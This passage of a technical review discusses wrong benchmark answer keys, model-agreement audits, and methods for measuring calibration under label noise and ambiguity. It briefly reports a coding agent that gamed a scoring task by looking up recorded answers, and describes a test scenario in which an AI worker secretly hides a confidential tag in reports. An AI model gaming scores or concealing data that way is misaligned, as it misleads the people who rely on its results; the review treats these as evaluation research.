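Agreement among models can reveal flawed questions that a correlation misses. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. On one question, all 37 models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. The same happened with 36 of the models on six other questions. In six of these seven cases, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

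In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published a larger test, which included the question about imports and GDP. They put 5,406 MMLU questions to four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. EconoTimes reports that on 69 questions, all twelve models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a different option on the second.

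The key was wrong in 91% of the unanimous disagreements, even if it turns out to be right in all six unsettled cases. MMLU-Redux's experts had already corrected 34 of the 63 wrong keys, which independently confirms those errors. The other 29 errors were new and rest on Yue and Vance's own review.

But the twelve models unanimously rejected only 34 (40%) of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected in this set of questions. Requiring all twelve to agree is very strict. If each model independently had a 93% chance of answering a mis-keyed question correctly, all twelve would do so only 42% of the time. Some models may also have memorized a wrong key or learned the same misconception as its author. Accepting ten or eleven votes out of twelve would find more errors but probably also flag more correct keys.

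Combining the two searches gives a rough estimate of how many keys are wrong. The MMLU-Redux experts had found 34 of the 63 errors that the models exposed, or 54%. If they found the same share of all wrong keys, their 85 corrections imply a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. The true number may be higher, because obvious mistakes are probably the easiest to find in both searches. If 2.9% of the keys were wrong, at random, a calibrated model with 95% accuracy would look overconfident by 2.7 points, compared with the 6.1 points calculated earlier for a rate of 6.5%.

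### The medical audit

*From Small to Large* tested a similar signal on medical questions. Twelve models answered 3,076 questions, and none gave the keyed answer on 107 of them. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. The two-stage audit of answer keys described earlier covered 612 questions, including all 107. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, was not one of the twelve models. It was not told why a question had been included, and it had to choose its own answer before judging the key.

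| Questions | Audited | Flaws upheld | Wrong or outdated keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 (13%) | 6 |
| All twelve models miss the question | 107 | 65 (61%) | 19 |
| All twelve models match the key (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Flaws were far more common when every model contradicted the key. Of the 65 flawed questions that every model missed, 46 had an equally defensible alternative answer or were ambiguous or otherwise faulty, rather than having a plainly wrong key. One asks whether the Barthel index, a score of how well a patient manages everyday activities, is an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke when used alone. The key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no".

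At least eight models agreed on an answer other than the key's for 94 questions, and the reviewers confirmed a flaw in 59 of these (63%). This is well below the 91% for MMLU, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because Yue and Vance required all twelve models to agree and may have counted as wrong some keys that *From Small to Large* would have classed as defensible.

The auditor accepted the answer key on all 60 control questions, which all twelve models had answered correctly. This is only partly reassuring, because an auditor that made the same mistakes as the models would also accept the key whenever they did and reject it whenever they all rejected it. The reviewers did not simply follow the models, since they confirmed no flaw in 35 of the 94 questions. However, language models did both reviews, and no clinician ruled on the disputed keys.

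Removing all 125 flawed questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the models' ranking. If an overconfident model's average confidence stayed the same, the measured gap between its confidence and its accuracy would shrink by the same amount.

### Shared errors

Answers from twelve models are not twelve independent pieces of evidence, because the models learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models using the same MMLU results from 71 models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among three wrong options. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Bradley found the same tendency on MMLU-Pro, where every pair of the 37 models shared wrong answers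 more often than chance would predict.

Wrong keys exaggerate this correlation, however. If two models both give the right answer to a mis-keyed question, the benchmark records two identical errors. Suppose 3% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong and two models make their real mistakes independently. If both are 70% accurate, they will have chosen the same answer on about 40% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If both are 85% accurate, this rises to 60%, because mis-keyed questions make up a larger share of the questions where both are marked wrong. So part of the extra agreement between accurate models may come from wrong keys.

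Agreement among repeated answers from a single model is much weaker evidence of a flawed item than agreement among different models. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each medical question and examined the questions on which all eight agreed. The unanimous answer contradicted the key in 13.4% of these cases on MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, and in 79.0% on the much harder MedXpertQA. Some of those keys may be wrong, but it would be rash to assume that most are.

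Outside evidence was more useful for identifying wrong answers than asking for more opinions. When the researchers retrieved documents that argued against a unanimous answer and asked the question again, 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers in that test.

The MMLU result holds even if models share errors, because Yue and Vance measured directly how often the key was wrong, without assuming that the models err independently. But the result may not apply to harder benchmarks. Strong models rarely make the same real mistake on MMLU, so when they all disagree with the key, the key is usually wrong. They share many more real mistakes on expert-level questions, so the same level of agreement there is weaker evidence of a wrong key.

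Using a different model to correct the key reduces the circularity described earlier but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model is 95% confident and 80% accurate, and the key is perfect. A second model shares half of its mistakes, and researchers change the key to match wherever the two agree. Every change introduces an error, but the first model's measured accuracy rises to 90% and its apparent overconfidence falls from 15 points to 5.

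### What independent experts add

An expert can use information that the models' answers don't contain. A native Thai speaker reviewing Thai exam questions for Truong and colleagues found one that asks how many nouns are in a passage. The correct answer is seven, but seven isn't among the options. The reviewer realized that the software used to copy the exam had probably misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar-looking numeral for three.

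Experts can also check questions on which the models accept the key. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could check the labels in BLiMP, a set of paired English sentences in which one is meant to be more acceptable than the other. A panel of models agreed with the majority of human judges on 94.9% of pairs but found only 11% of the pairs with doubtful labels. A reviewer that almost never questions the label will agree with people most of the time on any benchmark where most labels are right.

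Experts also miss errors. The MMLU-Redux experts had missed 29 of the 63 wrong keys that Yue and Vance confirmed, so experts and models each found errors that the other missed. To keep their judgement independent, experts should decide on an answer before seeing the models' answers. They should also check a random sample of the questions on which the models match the key, since reviewing disputed questions alone can only raise measured accuracy.

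The wrong keys that unanimous disagreement misses matter most for comparing models. In Yue and Vance's study, all twelve models gave the same right answer on 61 questions with wrong keys, so correcting those keys would add 1.1 points to each model's accuracy without changing their ranking. On the 51 known errors that unanimous disagreement missed, at least one model gave a different answer from the rest or matched the wrong key. Correcting those keys could raise one model's accuracy while lowering another's.

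## Measuring calibration when the key cannot be trusted

Experts rarely have time to check every key in a large benchmark, and they miss some errors when they do. But calibration error depends only on the average accuracy in each confidence group, so researchers can correct for random key errors if they know how many keys are wrong, even if they don't know which ones.

### Correcting for random errors in the key

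The key-error formula gives the measured accuracy that a certain true accuracy would produce. Solving it for the true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − ε/(K − 1)) / (1 − ε − ε/(K − 1))

where ε is the key-error rate and K is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 400 answers to four-option questions with an average confidence of 96%, and 352 of them (88%) match the key. It looks overconfident by 8 points. If 5% of the keys are wrong, the estimated true accuracy is (0.88 − 0.0167) / (0.95 − 0.0167), or 92.5%, and the overconfidence is only 3.5 points.

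The answer changes a lot with the assumed error rate.

| Assumed ε | Estimated true accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.0% | +8.0 points |
| 2% | 89.7% | +6.3 points |
| 5% | 92.5% | +3.5 points |
| 8% | 95.5% | +0.5 points |
| 10% | 97.7% | −1.7 points |
| 12% | 100.0% | −4.0 points |

Each additional percentage point of ε, the key's error rate, raises the estimated accuracy by about one point. An error rate above 12% would imply an accuracy of more than 100%, so, ignoring sampling error, the results set an upper limit on ε. This limit holds only if the key's errors are random, because a model that has memorized the key can match it even where it is wrong.

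Few benchmarks have a precise estimate of ε. If experts checked 200 randomly chosen questions and found ten wrong keys, the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 9%. In the example, the model could then be anything from 5 points overconfident to slightly underconfident. Experts can also miss errors. Estimates of the error rate in FrontierMath, for example, rose from about 5% to 42%.

Penso uses the inverted formula to define a noise-robust calibration error:

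(1/m) × Σ |estimated true accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

The sum runs over m groups with equal numbers of answers, and any estimated accuracy below 0 is set to 0 and any above 1 is set to 1. Penso corrects a classifier by picking the temperature that minimizes this error. Ordinary temperature scaling made three medical image classifiers worse when 20% of the labels were wrong. The table shows the ECE on correctly labelled test images for the same 50-layer network.

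| Images | Ordinary fit, 20% wrong labels | Noise-robust fit, 20% wrong labels | Ordinary fit, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 11.8% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Skin lesions | 16.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Colon tissue | 12.9% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

The noise-robust fit did almost as well as a fit to correct labels, but Penso had supplied it with the true error rate. In a more realistic test, the training program estimated the error rates from the faulty labels. This worked on most datasets but could fail on the chest X-rays, where more than 60% of the images belonged to one category. With 5% of the labels wrong, the noise-robust fit left an ECE of 12.9%, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary fit.

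Penso also tested assuming an incorrect rate of wrong labels. When 20% of the labels were wrong, a wide range of assumed rates gave better calibration than ordinary temperature scaling. Ordinary temperature scaling is a weak baseline here, since it amounts to assuming that no labels are wrong.

Some labelling mistakes are more common between particular categories, such as two similar skin conditions. For these, Penso replaces ε with a table of how often each true label is recorded as every other label. Like confident learning, this method does not transfer easily to multiple-choice benchmarks.

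Both versions require the mistakes in the labels to be unrelated to the classifier's own mistakes. Penso's experiments meet this condition because the wrong labels were added at random. Real benchmarks may not meet it, since a model may have learned the same misconceptions as the people who wrote the key. If it has, the correction will overestimate the model's accuracy by making up for a loss that never occurred.

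An audit of the model's answers avoids this assumption. If experts check 100 of the example's 400 answers, chosen at random, and find five right answers marked wrong and one wrong answer marked right, true accuracy is about 4 points higher than the measured 88%, whatever caused the mistakes. The standard error of this adjustment is about 2.4 points, so a precise result would require many more checks in every confidence group.

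### Correcting scores for faulty observations

Meteorologists have a similar problem because their instruments are sometimes wrong. Suppose it rains on 70% of a certain kind of day, but the rain gauge misses one wet day in ten. The gauge records rain on 63% of the days, so a forecaster who says 63% gets a better Brier score than one who correctly says 70%.

Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that proper scoring rules reward good forecasts of the observations, which are not always good forecasts of the truth. The scores also depend on the quality of the observations, so a change in the instruments can hide a real change in the forecasts. Ferro proposes "error-corrected" scoring rules that remove the bias. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, note that even in meteorology only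 a few studies have dealt with errors in the data used to check forecasts.

For a benchmark with random key errors, one can derive a corrected Brier score from the same principle. Write δ for ε/(K − 1). An answer given with confidence p then scores

- [(1 − δ)(1 − p)² − εp²] / (1 − ε − δ) if it matches the key
- [(1 − ε)p² − δ(1 − p)²] / (1 − ε − δ) if it does not

On average, the corrected score equals the Brier score that a correct key would give. In the earlier example of two models that are always right, the model reporting 93.5% confidence had a better ordinary Brier score than the one reporting 99.5% when 6.5% of the keys were wrong. On four-option questions, their corrected scores average 0.004 and 0.00003 respectively, so the better-calibrated second model now scores better.

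A corrected Brier score is informative only as an average. On a single answer, the second model scores −0.07 if it matches the key and 1.01 if it doesn't. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of either model's average is about 0.008, which is larger than both averages. The difference between the averages has a standard error of only about 0.001, because the same wrong keys affect both models. The corrected score is therefore better for comparing models on the same questions than for judging one model alone.

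### Calibrating to a spread of opinion

These corrections assume that each question has one right answer. When informed annotators disagree for good reasons, the annotator distribution is a better target than a corrected key. In the artificial example described earlier, Tao and colleagues fit temperature scaling to majority votes instead. This lowered the ECE against the majority labels but raised it against labels drawn from the annotator distribution. Platt scaling and histogram binning, two other standard recalibration methods, had the same effect.

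The proof starts from items on which the annotators disagree but the classifier picks the majority label. Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 between two labels on every such item, and the classifier is 90% confident in the majority label. Raising the classifier's confidence always reduces the loss against majority votes, so the best temperature for these items is as low as possible. But the loss against the annotator distribution is smallest at 70% confidence, which requires a temperature of about 2.6. The classifier's mistakes on other items push the fitted temperature up. Fitting to majority votes still leaves it too low as long as the classifier is more confident than the annotators on the disputed items.

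Tao and colleagues also prove that if a classifier's confidence does not depend on how much annotators disagree, its error on an item grows with their disagreement. A classifier that is always 95% confident is 5 points too confident when 90% of annotators choose its answer, and 35 points too confident when only 60% do. Both proofs concern individual items under simplified conditions and do not guarantee any particular ECE for a whole dataset.

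The proposed remedies change the labels used to fit the correction, without retraining the network. The simplest fits a single temperature to the full annotator distribution. A variant that needs fewer annotations uses one randomly chosen annotator's label per item. Over many items, these labels reproduce the 70-to-30 split, so the fitted temperature is almost the same. A more flexible method, Dirichlet-Soft, replaces each category's raw score with a weighted combination of all the scores.

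Many datasets keep only the majority vote. For these, Tao and colleagues propose label-smooth temperature scaling, which takes part of the probability from each majority label and spreads it evenly over all the categories. The part it takes is one minus the classifier's average confidence in the majority labels, or 20% if that confidence is 80%.

The tests used ChaosNLI and three image datasets, with two networks for each dataset. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each small photograph, and ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST contain images of skin conditions. The table gives one network's ECE for each dataset, measured against labels drawn from the annotator distribution.

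| Dataset | No correction | Temperature, majority votes | Temperature, one random label per item | Dirichlet-Soft | Temperature, smoothed majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| ChaosNLI | 27.8% | 10.6% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| ISIC 2019 | 25.9% | 18.7% | 10.1% | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| DermaMNIST | 34.6% | 22.3% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

Unlike in the artificial example, temperature scaling on majority votes improved calibration for all eight networks, but it left much more error than the methods that took disagreement into account. One random label per item worked about as well as the full distribution, with a difference of at most 0.6 points. This suggests that benchmark designers could collect a single label per item, as they often do now, provided that they assign annotators at random.

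Smoothing the majority votes is riskier because it relies on the classifier's confidence to estimate how much people disagree. With the second network on ISIC 2019, it reduced the ECE only from 17.0% to 15.5%. The results for skin images are also less realistic than the others. No public dataset recorded how several dermatologists read each ISIC image, so Tao and colleagues simulated the annotators. The simulated disagreement depended on the diagnosis but not on how clear the image was.

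Majority votes cause a similar problem for prediction sets, which are lists of answers meant to include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. When annotators split 70 to 30 on an item, a list containing only the majority label always includes the keyed answer but leaves out the answer that 30% of annotators chose. David Stutz and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023. Tao and colleagues report that prediction sets fitted to majority votes on dermatology data covered up to 10% too few of the annotators' answers, and that drawing labels from the annotator distribution corrected this. Penso notes that ignoring random label mistakes tends to make prediction sets too large instead.

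The same labels can lead to opposite corrections, depending on the method. Suppose one randomly chosen annotator labels each item, and 20% of the labels differ from what most people would say. Penso's method would treat these labels as mistakes and remove their effect, whereas Tao and colleagues' method would treat them as legitimate opinions and lower the model's confidence to match. The labels alone don't show which is right, so someone has to judge whether the minority answers are defensible, at least for a random sample of items, before choosing a correction.

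### Questions with several answers or meanings

For a question with several valid answers, the natural solution is a key that lists them all and accepts any of them, but it is hard to make the list complete.

In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) found errors and omissions in AmbigQA, a dataset that lists an answer for each meaning of an ambiguous question. They compiled a more carefully checked set of 100 questions, mostly from AmbigQA, and asked models to list all plausible answers. They scored the lists with F1, which rewards a model for including valid answers and leaving out invalid ones. GPT-5.5 had an F1 score of 68 out of 100 on the checked set and 47 on 1,000 questions from the original. The questions were not the same, but Tang and colleagues think annotation errors probably caused much of the difference.

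When a question is ambiguous, an evaluator can ask a clarified question for each meaning and grade each answer against its own key. For example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" could refer to the 1967 film, with Sterling Holloway, or the 2016 film, with Scarlett Johansson, so the evaluator can ask about each film separately. Adding both names to the original question's key is not enough, because the person asking wants only one of them.

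Tang and colleagues require a valid clarification to have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. They group clarifications that lead to the same answer and count each group as one. Each valid answer then corresponds to exactly one group, provided that every answer has at least one clarification. They acknowledge that a clarification could satisfy these rules while asking about something unrelated that happens to have the same answer.

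Once the questions are clear, the usual definition of calibration applies. If a model is 95% confident in Holloway for the 1967 film and 60% confident in Johansson for the 2016 film, those count as two ordinary items. But as with *The Office*, the right confidence for the original question also depends on how many people mean each version. Grading each interpretation separately tests the model's knowledge of the films but not its judgement of what people mean.

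A model may also have learned about only one of the films a question could refer to. It would then have no reason to request clarification, and its confidence would be too high even if its answer were right for that film. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish a question's ambiguity from the part of it that a particular model can act on.

CircleClar estimates that part by having the model list possible answers, write a clarified question for each, and answer each clarified question several times. It keeps an answer only if the model reliably returns to it. CircleClar had the best F1 score in seven of twelve model-dataset combinations. However, it can't detect a factual mistake that the model repeats every time, and it gives a rare interpretation the same weight as a common one.

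Nahum and colleagues estimate ambiguity without generating answers at all. Earlier methods have a model answer several clarified versions of a question, then calculate

ambiguity = entropy of all the answers − average entropy of the answers to each clarified version

Suppose 80% of people asking when *The Office* ended mean the American series. The entropy of their intended meanings is about 0.50 in natural-log units. If a model knows that the American series ended in 2013 and the British one in 2003, the formula also gives 0.50. But if the model wrongly believes that both ended in 2013, the formula gives zero, even though the question is still ambiguous. The formula can also overstate the ambiguity when a model changes its answer because of a small change in wording.

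Nahum and colleagues avoid both errors by grouping clarifications with the same meaning and calculating the entropy of the groups. Their method used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens than the answer-based methods. But it detects ambiguous questions only slightly better, and is not reliable enough to sort a benchmark's questions automatically. It also doesn't detect questions with several right answers, such as a request to name one princess in *Frozen*, because they have only one meaning.

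### Platinum benchmarks

Another approach is to make the questions and keys good enough that no correction is necessary. In *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2024) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to minimize label errors and ambiguities, and called the results "platinum benchmarks". Leading models at the time still failed some simple tasks, including elementary-school word problems, and some of the failures followed previously unidentified patterns. Label errors in the original benchmarks had obscured these failures.

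Clean keys are especially important for testing very high confidence. Suppose a model is right on 99% of the questions it answers with 99% confidence. If 1% of the keys are wrong, it will appear to make about twice as many mistakes as it does. The benchmark must also be large enough. On 100 clean questions, a model with 99% accuracy makes one mistake on average and a model with 97% accuracy makes three, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

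A cleaned benchmark may not represent the questions people ask. Short factual questions and simple calculations are easier to verify than research problems or medical advice, so careful cleaning could leave a disproportionate number of easy questions. Models tend to be more overconfident on hard questions, so a benchmark that has lost many of them could make a model look better calibrated than it is in use. Cleaning also removes ambiguous questions, on which users may most need to know how far to trust an answer. Researchers can keep more hard questions by repairing them instead of deleting them, but a repaired question no longer tests how the model responds to the original wording.

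### Questions with exactly known probabilities

Even a perfect key records only one outcome for each question. If a model estimates a 20% chance that a company will default and the company defaults, the outcome doesn't show whether 20% was a good estimate. LifeEval avoided this problem by taking the true probabilities from life tables. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses three small invented worlds in which the probability of every outcome can be calculated.

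In one of them, an AI worker files reports, each with a random 16-letter identifier. Half the time, the worker secretly replaces one of the letters with a confidential one-letter tag, at a position that depends on the type of report. A memo gives the identifier, the report type and a range of m letters that includes the tag. The model must estimate the probability that the worker hid the tag.

If the letter at the relevant position is outside the range, the probability is zero. If it is inside, there are two possible explanations. With a hidden tag, the tag must be that letter, which has a probability of 1/26. Without one, the tag can be any letter in the range, with a probability of m/26, and the random letter must happen to be the one observed, with a probability of 1/26. The two explanations are equally likely beforehand, so

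P(hidden tag) = (1/26) / (1/26 + m/26²) = 26 / (26 + m)

This is 0.76 for a range of eight letters and 0.96 when the memo gives the exact tag.

The other two worlds are about whether a journal or conference will accept a paper and whether a company will default on its debts. Dai and colleagues specify how likely each combination of facts is and which combinations lead to acceptance or default. Each memo includes only some of the facts. To find the exact probability, they add up the probabilities of all the combinations that fit the memo and calculate what share of the total leads to acceptance or default. The memos use a fixed phrase for each fact, so turning the facts into text doesn't change the probability.

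Models do not see the rules and must learn from example memos with known outcomes. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact probability and the model's estimate, where zero is perfect. If the exact probability is 0.87, an estimate of 0.50 scores about 0.30. Dai and colleagues gave each of 16 models 25 examples. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best average score on papers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best on hidden tags and company defaults.

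More examples did not always help. On the papers, going from zero to 50 examples improved the score of Jev, a model designed to return probabilities, from 0.248 to 0.203, but worsened GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. In this world, 24.1% of papers are accepted. A model that ignored the memos and gave every paper a 24.1% chance would score about 0.36, which is better than GPT-5.6 Luna's score with 50 examples, and its ECE would be zero.

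ProbabilityBench can also test the measures that researchers use elsewhere. Dai and colleagues estimated the multicalibration error, a measure of the largest calibration gap across many subgroups, from samples of recorded outcomes. The estimate was positive at every sample size even for the exact probabilities, although it shrank as the samples grew. The ECE has the same weakness. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, its measured accuracy will differ from 80% by about 3 points on average. A small ECE on a benchmark of 1,000 questions could therefore be due entirely to chance.

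Exact probabilities also help expose copied answers. Dai and colleagues gave a coding agent the recorded outcomes of the test cases and asked it to write a program that scored as highly as possible. One program for predicting company defaults looked up the answers and scored 100%, although even the best possible use of the memos had an expected accuracy of 97.5%. When they scored its predictions against the exact probabilities, its accuracy was 96.1%. With an ordinary answer key, the highest achievable accuracy is unknown, so a perfect score could come from memorization or real ability.

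A good result on ProbabilityBench does not show that a model is calibrated on ordinary questions, because the benchmark's worlds are artificial and its uncertainty is of a different kind. Even a perfect model would be unsure on ProbabilityBench, since the memo leaves out facts that affect the outcome, whereas on most MMLU questions a model is unsure because it does not know the answer. A model could therefore estimate the risk of default accurately and still be overconfident about virology. A poor score is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the model failed to learn the rules from the examples rather than that it misjudged its own uncertainty.

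To measure calibration in real use, researchers would need a random sample of the questions people ask a model, along with its answers and its confidence in each. Experts could then check a random selection of answers at each level of confidence. When a question was ambiguous, they could ask the person who asked it what it meant, which is impossible with most benchmark questions.
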